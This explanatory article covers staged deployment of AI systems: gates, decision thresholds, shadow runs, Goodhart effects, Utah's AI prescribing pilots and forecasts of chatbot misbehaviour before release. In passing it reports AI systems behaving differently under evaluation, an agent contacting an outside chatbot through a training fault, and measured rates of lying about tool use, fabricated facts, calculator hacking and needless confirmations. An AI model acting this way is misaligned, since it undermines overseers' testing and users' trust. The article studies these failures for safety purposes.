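# Validating Staged Deployment of AI Systems and the Risk of Tuning Thresholds on Live Metrics

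## What staged deployment, thresholds and live metrics are

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in steps, each of which exposes more people to the system, lets it do more, or removes some of the human checking around it. The developer uses what it observes at one step to decide whether to take the next. Software companies have long released ordinary programs this way, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

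Developers also use observations from a rollout to adjust thresholds after launch. Many AI systems act only when a score crosses a threshold. For example, a filter blocks a request or a car brakes. Developers often adjust these thresholds in response to the same metrics they use to judge the rollout. A change can then improve the metrics while the system lets through as much harm as before, or more.

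The argument for deploying in stages is that testing beforehand can't catch everything. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large online services, explains that some defects in ordinary software will reach users because a test environment never quite matches the live one and tests probably miss some situations. With AI, some models can now also tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international review of AI risks. A good test result for such a model may not carry over to real use.

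### Stages and gates

A stage is a period of deployment with fixed rules for whom the system can affect, what it may do and how much humans check its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the life of the company's most capable models into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research the models run in isolated computing environments. Employees then use them for real work, and finally outside people and organisations get access. Before each move to a new stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

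Stages can differ in how much is automated as well as in how many users they reach. CSIRO's *Continuous Deployment for RAI*, a guide from Australia's national science agency (RAI stands for responsible AI), describes phased deployment as giving a new version to a subgroup of users while the old version runs alongside it. The guide adds that developers can also phase in automation, at a pace that depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much users trust the system's decisions. A clinic, for instance, could keep the same patients from one stage to the next but stop asking a doctor to approve every output.

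A gate is a review between two stages, where someone examines the evidence and decides whether the rollout goes on, waits or goes back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rules for models with dangerous capabilities, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who run the business therefore also decide at the gate, which is one reason to write down in advance what evidence would count.

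A rollback is a return to the previous version or stage. In 2026, OpenAI rolled back a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. Such a rollback stops further damage but cannot undo anything the system has already done.

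### Shadow runs, limited rollouts and A/B tests

In a shadow run, the developer feeds real inputs to a new system while its outputs affect nobody. For example, a new filter would score every request but block none, and any older filter would keep blocking requests as before. The developer learns which requests the new filter would have blocked, and how often, without exposing users to its mistakes.

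A limited rollout is a release to a small share of users or cases before general release. Engineers also call it a canary release, after the birds miners took underground because gas affected them first. Google calls the portion running the new version the canary, and everything still on the old version the control. A limited rollout reduces the number of failures a faulty release can cause. For example, if a release makes 20% of its requests fail but receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%.

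Like a canary release, an A/B test gives different versions to different groups at the same time and compares the results, and Google describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process". But operators run a canary release to catch a version that has made things worse, whereas they usually run an A/B test to find out which version works better for people. *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, adds that an A/B test can need days of data to reach statistical significance, while operators want a canary release to finish in minutes or hours. Using one rollout for both purposes can also interfere with the results. For AI systems, CSIRO recommends A/B tests in which the developer keeps the version with the best "ethical performance". This requires someone to measure ethical performance while the test is running, which is often difficult.

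### Decision thresholds and gate criteria

The word "threshold" has two meanings in discussions of deployment, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A decision threshold is the score at which a system acts. Most classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) produce a score for each case. Google's developer documentation gives the example of a spam filter. A message that scores 0.9995 is very likely spam and one that scores 0.0003 very likely is not, but a score of 0.6 is less clear. Somebody has to choose the value above which the program treats a message as spam. The program then applies that value to every message, perhaps millions of times a day.

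A gate criterion is a number or finding that the system must meet to pass a gate, or that triggers a rollback. It applies to the whole rollout. In Google's worked example, the criterion is the gap between the canary's error rate and the control's. If the gap grows too wide, the operator pauses the release and rolls it back, or calls in a human to investigate.

The "capability thresholds" of AI companies are gate criteria too, despite the name. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to not deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover security holes that nobody knew about and work out how to attack through them, even on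 many systems with strong defences, and it could do so without step-by-step human direction. That finding required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place, but it did not determine the score at which any filter within those safeguards should block a request.

Developers can tune both decision thresholds and gate criteria on live data. For example, if users complain about wrongly blocked requests, an engineer might raise the score needed for a block. For gate criteria, Google advises operators who have results from past canaries to set the parameters of new ones by typical failure rates instead of hypothetical worst cases. There are good reasons to adjust these criteria, since an overly strict definition of acceptable behaviour makes sound releases look bad, an overly loose one lets bad releases through, and the right setting changes as the service does.

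Whole frameworks can go out of date in the same way. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI regarded its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking. Still, a team whose release has just failed a criterion is badly placed to judge whether the criterion was too strict.

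### A filter with a million requests a day

In an invented example, a filter in front of an AI system scores 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At its first setting, it flags 1,080 requests, of which 80 are harmful and 1,000 are harmless. It misses the other 20 harmful requests.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
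| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 1,000 harmless requests that the filter flags are false alarms, or false positives. The 20 harmful requests that it lets through are missed harms, or false negatives. Three rates summarise the table:

- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are truly harmful: 80 / 1,080, or 7.4%.
- Recall is the share of truly harmful requests that the filter flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
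- The overall error rate is the share of all requests that the filter gets wrong in either direction: (1,000 + 20) / 1,000,000, or 0.102%.

A precision of 7.4% means that more than nine in ten flags are mistaken, even though the filter wrongly flags only about one harmless request in a thousand. Precision is this low because harmful requests are rare. Their prevalence, meaning their share of all requests, is 100 in a million, or 0.01%, so even a tiny error rate among harmless requests produces far more false alarms than true catches. If 1% of requests were harmful and the filter were exactly as good at telling them apart, it would catch 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests in a million and raise about 990 false alarms, giving a precision of 89%. Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as on the filter, and it can change from one stage to the next even if nobody has changed the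 system.

The prevalence in the example is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.01% of ChatGPT messages indicated possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compared the problem with medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones, so a developer who wants useful recall has to tolerate some false alarms. OpenAI also cautioned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the reported numbers. In the filter example, if reviewers read all million requests and mistook one in 10,000 harmless requests for harmful ones, they would add about 100 false cases to the 100 real ones, and the measured prevalence would double.

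The overall error rate is misleading for a different reason: it counts a wrongly blocked recipe and a missed request for help with a poisoning as one error each. False alarms make up 98% of the errors at the first setting, so tuning the filter to lower its error rate mostly means tuning it to raise fewer false alarms. Google's teaching material on classification gives the example of a model that never flags anything. When only 1% of cases are positive, that model is 99% accurate "despite being useless". The effect is stronger in the filter example. A filter that flagged nothing would make 100 errors a day, all of them missed harms, for an error rate of 0.01%. Switching the filter off would therefore cut the error rate to a tenth.

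### Live metrics and the outcomes they stand for

A live metric is a quantity that the developer computes from a system in use, such as user ratings, appeals against blocked requests or confirmed false alarms. The outcome is what the developer cares about, which for the filter is harm to people. The two can easily diverge. For example, appeals may fall because the filter blocks fewer innocent requests or because users have learned that appealing is pointless.

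Some outcomes also leave little trace in ordinary records. The table above includes the number of missed harms only because the example assumes it. An operator who reviews only flagged requests can calculate the filter's precision but not its recall. One remedy is a random audit, in which reviewers check a random sample of cases, including some the system did not flag. Another safeguard is a holdout, which is labelled data that the developer keeps out of tuning and uses only to judge the result.

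*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes the relation between metric and outcome. A decision-maker has a true goal, *G*, but does not know enough to act on it directly, so they rely on a proxy, *M*, and accept any state of the world in which *M* reaches some cut-off *c*. A gate criterion has this form. This works as long as high values of *M* go together with high values of *G*. Goodhart's law concerns the breakdown of that relationship. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

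Suppose the developer has released the filter to only some customers and will release it to the rest once it raises no more than 500 false alarms a day. It currently raises 1,000, so it fails this gate criterion. Engineers could train a model that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They could also keep the model and raise the decision threshold, which cuts false alarms but generally lets more harmful requests through. Or managers could decide that 1,000 false alarms a day are acceptable and change the criterion. Any of these changes would let the filter pass, and they would look identical on a dashboard that shows only "pass" or "fail".

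What an improved metric shows about safety during a rollout depends on what it measures. Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is evidence about missed harm, but only for known kinds of failure. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". A developer can count interruptions directly, but to know that the safeguards are no weaker, it also has to find out what they now let through.

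In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's decision to pull the model but worried more broadly about learning from deployment. He thought it can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch one marginal issue after another. Both approaches could produce the same falling count of incidents for some time.

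## How phased rollouts are structured and what each stage checks

A developer can widen a rollout by changing who is exposed to the system, what the system may do, how much of its work humans check, and how long each stage lasts. It helps to change these one at a time. If a company doubles the number of users and drops human review in the same week, and complaints then triple, it cannot easily tell which change was responsible.

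Operators usually limit exposure to a new version by restricting the traffic it receives. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36*, part of the Australian government's guidance for its own agencies, recommends checking the new version's health before it receives any requests. Health checks show that a service is running and can respond, but they can't show that its answers are right, so an AI system needs further checks at every step.

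GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes stages that gradually expand what an automated workflow may do to a software project. The workflow starts by only reporting, then proposes changes for people to preview. Next it may make real changes to a stand-in copy of the project, and finally to the live project. The preview tests whether the workflow chooses suitable changes. The copy reveals problems in applying them that a preview would miss, such as two runs colliding or a missing permission.

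People can check the system's outputs before or after they take effect, and they can check every output or only a sample. Moving from approval beforehand to review afterwards is a bigger change than it may seem, because reviewers can no longer prevent mistakes, only find them and limit the damage.

The length of a stage determines which problems have time to appear. A minimum length keeps a team from moving on after only a few hours of good results, and a maximum length forces someone to decide whether to continue.

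Someone has to decide what goes into each stage, what the stage should validate, who makes the decision at the gate and what triggers a rollback. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies automate the return to the last stable version for critical failures they have defined in advance, and leave other failures for a human to analyse. Automatic rollback works well for a crash or a surge in errors, but it doesn't respond to failures that nobody thought to define.

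### OpenAI's path from research to release

In OpenAI's November 2026 account, the three stages differ in who uses the model and what the company relies on for safety. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it cannot yet count on a model in training to behave as intended. As more people gain access, the company relies more on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, and on safeguards built into the surrounding system.

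A model may therefore enter the research stage before it has finished the safety training it needs for release. Before the model can leave this stage, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if, for example, it writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others simulate deployment by replaying records of staff using the company's coding assistant to see how the new model tends to behave.

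During internal deployment, the model can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and parts of its internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. It applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. It also generally requires employees who use the coding assistant to turn on a tool that checks potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. The stage is meant to show how the model behaves in real work, which informs the release decision.

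Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety evaluations. For its most advanced models, it also tests robustness with automated attacks and publishes the results in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. Outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. This review applies evidence from one stage directly to the next, but it covers only behaviour that the monitors detected. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse and can combine evidence from several accounts.

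The decision to advance a model is less clearly assigned than the tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that recommends safeguards, "may" examine the judgement made at each stage, so some models could advance without its attention. A safety review precedes every move, but readers can't tell from this how bad a test result would have to be to stop a model.

OpenAI has nevertheless held models back within a stage. On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a fault in the training environment. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company stopped the task only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The delay in stopping the task shows why a plan needs to say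 who can stop a stage, how quickly, and on what grounds.

### Whether staff use needs a gate

The evaluation organisation METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that risk begins before public release, which some developers have treated as the starting point. It wrote that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, exposes them to theft. METR wanted developers to evaluate dangerous capabilities earlier instead of "treating undeployed AI systems as completely safe".

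The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of internal deployment. A company's employees may be a tiny share of the people who will eventually use a model, but they may give it access that no outside customer could. An agent that damages the company's source code can also affect customers who have never used the agent.

There is a case for letting staff use a model early, but only in a small, closely watched stage with its own entry tests. Staff can report odd behaviour to the people who built the model, and the company can withdraw their access at once. Internal use also reveals problems that tests miss, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model. Excluding all staff until the evidence was complete would therefore remove one of the best sources of that evidence.

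Existing rules only partly cover internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, applies its risk processes to models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Deliberate misuse of a new model by an employee seems to fall outside that wording, though other company rules may cover it. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must address risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

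Gating only public release can also backfire. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Its examples include Anthropic's withholding of its model Claude Mythos from the public, for four months at the time of writing. During such a delay, the public cannot use the model, but the gate does not stop the developer from using it to build a stronger successor.

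### A minimum testing period before internal use

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November, annawang (2026) proposes requiring developers to test each new model for a fixed minimum period before using it internally for anything else.

The unit is a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model at some point in its training. The procedure would run as follows:

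1. A legislature sets the waiting period, perhaps 10 days at first and as many as 90 later.
2. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights.
3. For the length of the waiting period, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may also continue training it.
4. When the period ends, employees may use that checkpoint for other work.

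Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a developer could not file an early version and then deploy a later one under the same filing. The hash establishes which model the clock applies to and when it started, but it is not evidence of how well anyone tested the model in the meantime.

The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level would keep harmless small models exempt. A developer that said a model was not covered and later found that it was would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to address a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly trained one could counter.

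annawang considered a stricter version, in which the wait would also block the training of the next checkpoint, and rejected it for two reasons. Developers would have an incentive to take fewer checkpoints for testing. Delaying training would also create an "algorithmic overhang": researchers would go on finding better methods during the wait, and progress could then jump when training resumed.

Several parts of the design remain open. The clock could start at the first checkpoint, at the final one, or at any checkpoint similar enough to the model that staff eventually use. An early start delays release less, but the developer then has to show that the tested model still represents the deployed one. The size of the penalty and the time a standards body would have to confirm or cancel an emergency release are also undecided. The proper length of the wait is uncertain, but annawang expects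 it to grow because failures that involve many agents, long tasks or memory are harder to bring out in a short test. The rule applies only if a model is "substantially more capable", and the developer, which gains time if the answer is no, is the first to measure this.

The main drawback is slower research, but one estimate of the delay is surprisingly low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project to test a similar rule, which made companies wait before using a new model for their own AI research. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind. These figures depend on one forecasting model, and annawang's proposal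 would block other internal work as well.

Whether a small delay counts for or against the rule depends on its purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model contributes to internal AI research, and committed the company to 14 days as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Two weeks would slow an industry very little, but its value for testing one model depends on what testers can do in that time.

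In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waiting periods with a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it may spend on making AI more capable. They tentatively judge caps to be about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. But their subject is the pace of progress, and a cap could slow a company considerably without guaranteeing any testing of a particular model before staff begin to use it.

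### Two prescribing pilots in Utah

Utah's trials of AI prescribing have gates based on the number of patients. In 2024, the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive specific rules so that companies can test AI services under supervision. One agreement lets Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A later agreement, with Nolla Health, lets an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes its stages.

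| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days | Start treatment from a short list of topical drugs |
| Physician approves each case beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | Random samples | A weekly sample |

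Both plans loosen human checking in the same order, but they limit the system's actions differently. Starting a new drug is normally a bigger decision than renewing an old one, but Nolla's system can choose only from a few topical treatments, which may explain why the state accepted fewer cases with prior approval. Doctronic's system covers far more drugs, but it is not allowed to start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

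For renewals, each stage takes a patient's request and a medical assessment as input. The system has to verify the medication, ask about new side effects, check for allergies and interactions, and judge whether the drug still works. It must refer complex cases and those with conflicting information to a physician. In Phase One, physicians approve or refuse every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, and each disagreement between physician and system is analysed and scored for risk.

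The first gate uses those comparisons. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in Phase One before Phase Two begins. Reaching the minimum patient count should therefore not be enough. The office receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, adds that the reports list renewal requests, the system's acceptances and refusals, and the physicians' decisions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same limits of 250 and 1,000 patients.

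*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead puts the requirement at the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random review of about 10%. Under a single count of 250 patients, each renewing one drug, physicians would see about 1.3 renewals per drug before the gate if the renewals were spread evenly over all 192 drugs. In practice, most renewals would be for common drugs, and some drugs might have none. A separate count for each class would make it much harder for antidepressants to pass the gate because of a good record on blood pressure tablets.

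In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately, objecting that the system would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician still reviewed every decision in Phase One. That addresses the concern well for Phase One patients, but not for those in later phases, who could receive the drug before any physician had looked at the case.

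Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in roughly six or seven of every 100 cases. Under Phase Two, they would disagree after the prescription had gone out.

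A disagreement is not necessarily dangerous. After about three months, a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incident and no reported case above "minor-to-moderate risk". But Doctronic supplied the risk analyses, and its own physicians made the comparisons. The state has since begun an independent review, which is a sounder gate. An outside red team, a group that tries to make a system fail, also found possible weaknesses under hostile use, but the office judged that the guardrails greatly limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

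The state focused on safety first and scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. This protects patients, but officials must decide whether to accept the extra risk of Phase Two before they have solid evidence of how patients benefit from the service.

### GPT-2 and release by type of user

Staged release was contested when OpenAI tried it with GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In February 2019, the company published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited how capable the available model was rather than who could use it.

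*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI spaced out its GPT-2 releases to give people time to study the models, discuss their social effects and look for misuse before a more capable version came out. Research partners received larger versions early to study, for example, whether readers found the models' text credible and whether software could detect it. Before each step, OpenAI also considered how soon others were likely to build an equivalent model, since holding GPT-2 back would achieve less once they had.

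By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In surveys by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above 6.72 for the next largest, which supported the view that the final step was small. The lack of observed misuse was weaker evidence, because anyone who had downloaded the model could run it privately. Nobody can recall a model from other people's computers, so OpenAI needed enough evidence at each gate to justify a permanent step.

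Developers who keep a model on their own servers can instead choose which users get which abilities. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind model for the life sciences, which 日本時事新聞 describes as open only to vetted experts.

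At this kind of gate, the developer judges the applicant as well as the model. It must establish who is asking, what they intend to do and whether they can keep the access secure. Rollback is simple because the developer can close an account. The gate can fail if an intruder takes over the account of a genuine hospital that has passed the check.

A developer that releases a system by type of user might keep that division indefinitely instead of moving to general release. If it does plan to widen access, evidence from the first group applies only partly to later users. Security specialists can find flaws that ordinary users would never encounter, but their testing can't show how well a filter works on requests from teenagers or fraudsters, or on millions of routine requests.

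### What different gates can pass by mistake

A waiting period is useful because managers can't easily dispute whether it has ended, even after a disappointing test. But a gate based only on time will pass a model that nobody tested, or one whose testers spent most of the period waiting for equipment. It can also pass a system that happened to have a quiet two weeks. Longer waits help catch slow failures only if someone is using or testing the system in ways that could expose them.

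Requiring a minimum number of cases guarantees that the system gets some use, but it gives 250 simple renewals the same weight as 250 difficult ones. A busy service can also reach the minimum too quickly. A renewed prescription may last 90 days, so an AI system could process all the required cases before the first patient has finished the tablets or a slow side effect has appeared. Setting requirements for each drug class and adding a follow-up period would address much of this. How much risk 100 or 500 clean cases can rule out is a separate statistical question.

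Gates based on evidence come closest to testing whether the system is safe enough, but they also leave the most room for error. Reviewers may rely on a test that doesn't resemble real use, or on physicians who approve the system's suggestions out of habit. They may also explain away a bad result when they would have accepted a good one without explanation. An evidence gate is only as strict as the people who interpret the evidence, so it matters that Doctronic's own physicians produced the first agreement figures.

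These gates work better together because they fail in different circumstances. A developer could require at least 60 days, at least 250 cases in each important group, and no unresolved serious failure, with someone outside the product team judging the last condition. But any one of these gates can delay the rollout, and a pilot with a fixed end date has limited room for delay. Doctronic's pilot was to last 12 months and was still in Phase One after five. The longer such a pilot stays under full review, the less time remains to observe the system when reviewers check only samples, which is what the earlier phases were meant to prepare for.

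## Testing on real traffic before users see the output

Even a small, closely watched stage exposes some people to the new system's mistakes. A shadow run can give the developer some of the same evidence without that exposure. For language models, OpenAI has developed a related method that replays recorded conversations with an unreleased model. Its researchers have checked the method's forecasts of the models' behavior against what the models did after release.

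### How a shadow run works

A shadow run has four steps:

1. The developer copies each incoming request, or a random share of them, and sends the copy to the new system (the candidate). The old system still receives the original.
2. The candidate processes the copy under conditions as close as possible to real service, with the same settings and the same information.
3. The developer blocks the candidate's effects. Its output goes into a log, and the user sees only the old system's output. If the candidate can act, for example by sending emails or changing records, the developer has to intercept those actions too.
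4. Engineers compare the two sets of outputs, and reviewers label cases to establish which system was right, preferably without knowing which output came from which.

Blocking the candidate system's effects takes care. For example, if it shares a database with the live system, it could change a record that the live system then reads, and the run would no longer be harmless.

Reviewers can save a lot of work by labelling only the cases on which the systems disagree. Suppose the developer of the filter in the earlier example, which flags 1,080 of a million requests, tests a new filter in a shadow run. The new filter flags 900 requests, including 700 that the old one also flags. Reviewers then read the 580 requests that only one filter flagged. They find 10 harmful requests among the 380 that only the old filter flagged, and 15 among the 200 that only the new one flagged. The new filter would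 therefore catch five more harmful requests a day and raise 185 fewer false alarms. Reviewers don't need to read the requests that both filters let through to make this comparison, but without reading them they can't tell how much harm both filters miss.

A team may also adjust the threshold during the shadow run, as happened with a classifier for humanitarian news. The team then needs fresh data to judge the adjusted version.

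*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a shadow stage on upgrades to a simulated robot's skills. Each new version had to pass compatibility checks, a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then a shadow run before it could take over. The shadow run revealed 40% of the regressions (ways an upgrade made the robot worse) that the sandbox alone had missed. When the researchers installed each upgrade without any checks, 60% of activations were unsafe by the sixth round. With the full procedure, none were unsafe, and task success fell only from 72.9% to 67.4%. That safety gain came from the whole procedure, not just the shadow run. The "live" conditions were also simulated, so the 40% figure may not carry over to robots in a real warehouse.

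### Reactions that a shadow run cannot record

A shadow run gives no evidence of how people or the world would respond to the candidate's outputs, because nobody receives them. If a new filter blocked a request, the user might rephrase it, appeal or give up, and someone with bad intentions might keep trying until a request got through. In a shadow run, they all respond to the old filter's decision instead. Similarly, when a system is meant to advise physicians, a log can show how often it agreed with them, but not whether they would have checked less carefully after seeing its recommendations.

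This matters more when one decision affects the next. A filter makes one decision per request, so most of its log remains informative. An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task. If the developer intercepts its first command, the files stay as they were, and the agent chooses its second command in a situation that would not arise in real use. As the task continues, the log increasingly records how the agent behaves when its actions have no effect.

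### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Chat models face this problem at every turn, because each reply shapes the user's next message. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid much of it by simulating only one reply at a time. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in service. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
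2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers have not yet listed.
4. The researchers add any important new kind to their list and freeze a grader for each category. A grader is a fixed set of instructions with which another AI model decides whether a reply shows that behaviour. The share of replies it marks becomes the forecast.
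5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X continues conversations that users had with model Y. For example, they use the rate of a misbehaviour in 5.4 → 5.2 to forecast its rate in GPT-5.4 before that model has any users.

They applied the method to four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine covered behaviour such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. They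 also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe a large part of ChatGPT's traffic but not all of it, and people may well behave differently in temporary chats.

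### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's existing set of "Challenging Prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This set covered nine of the categories. The second assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time across all tracked categories. Of these cases, in those that Challenging Prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

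The 92% is 12 out of only 13 cases, and the 54% is 7 out of 13. Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right in 9 out of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When changes of every size are counted, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. This much smaller lead is a better guide to what a reviewer could expect at a gate, because a developer learns only after release which rates have changed by 1.5-fold.

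The forecast rates were often close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15. Over 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and a method can achieve a high correlation largely by reflecting those differences, which the previous model's rates would also show.

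The GPT-5.4 results include some excellent forecasts and some very poor ones. The table gives a selection, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
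| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most useful result. The rate more than tripled, and a reviewer who saw the forecast before release would have expected it.

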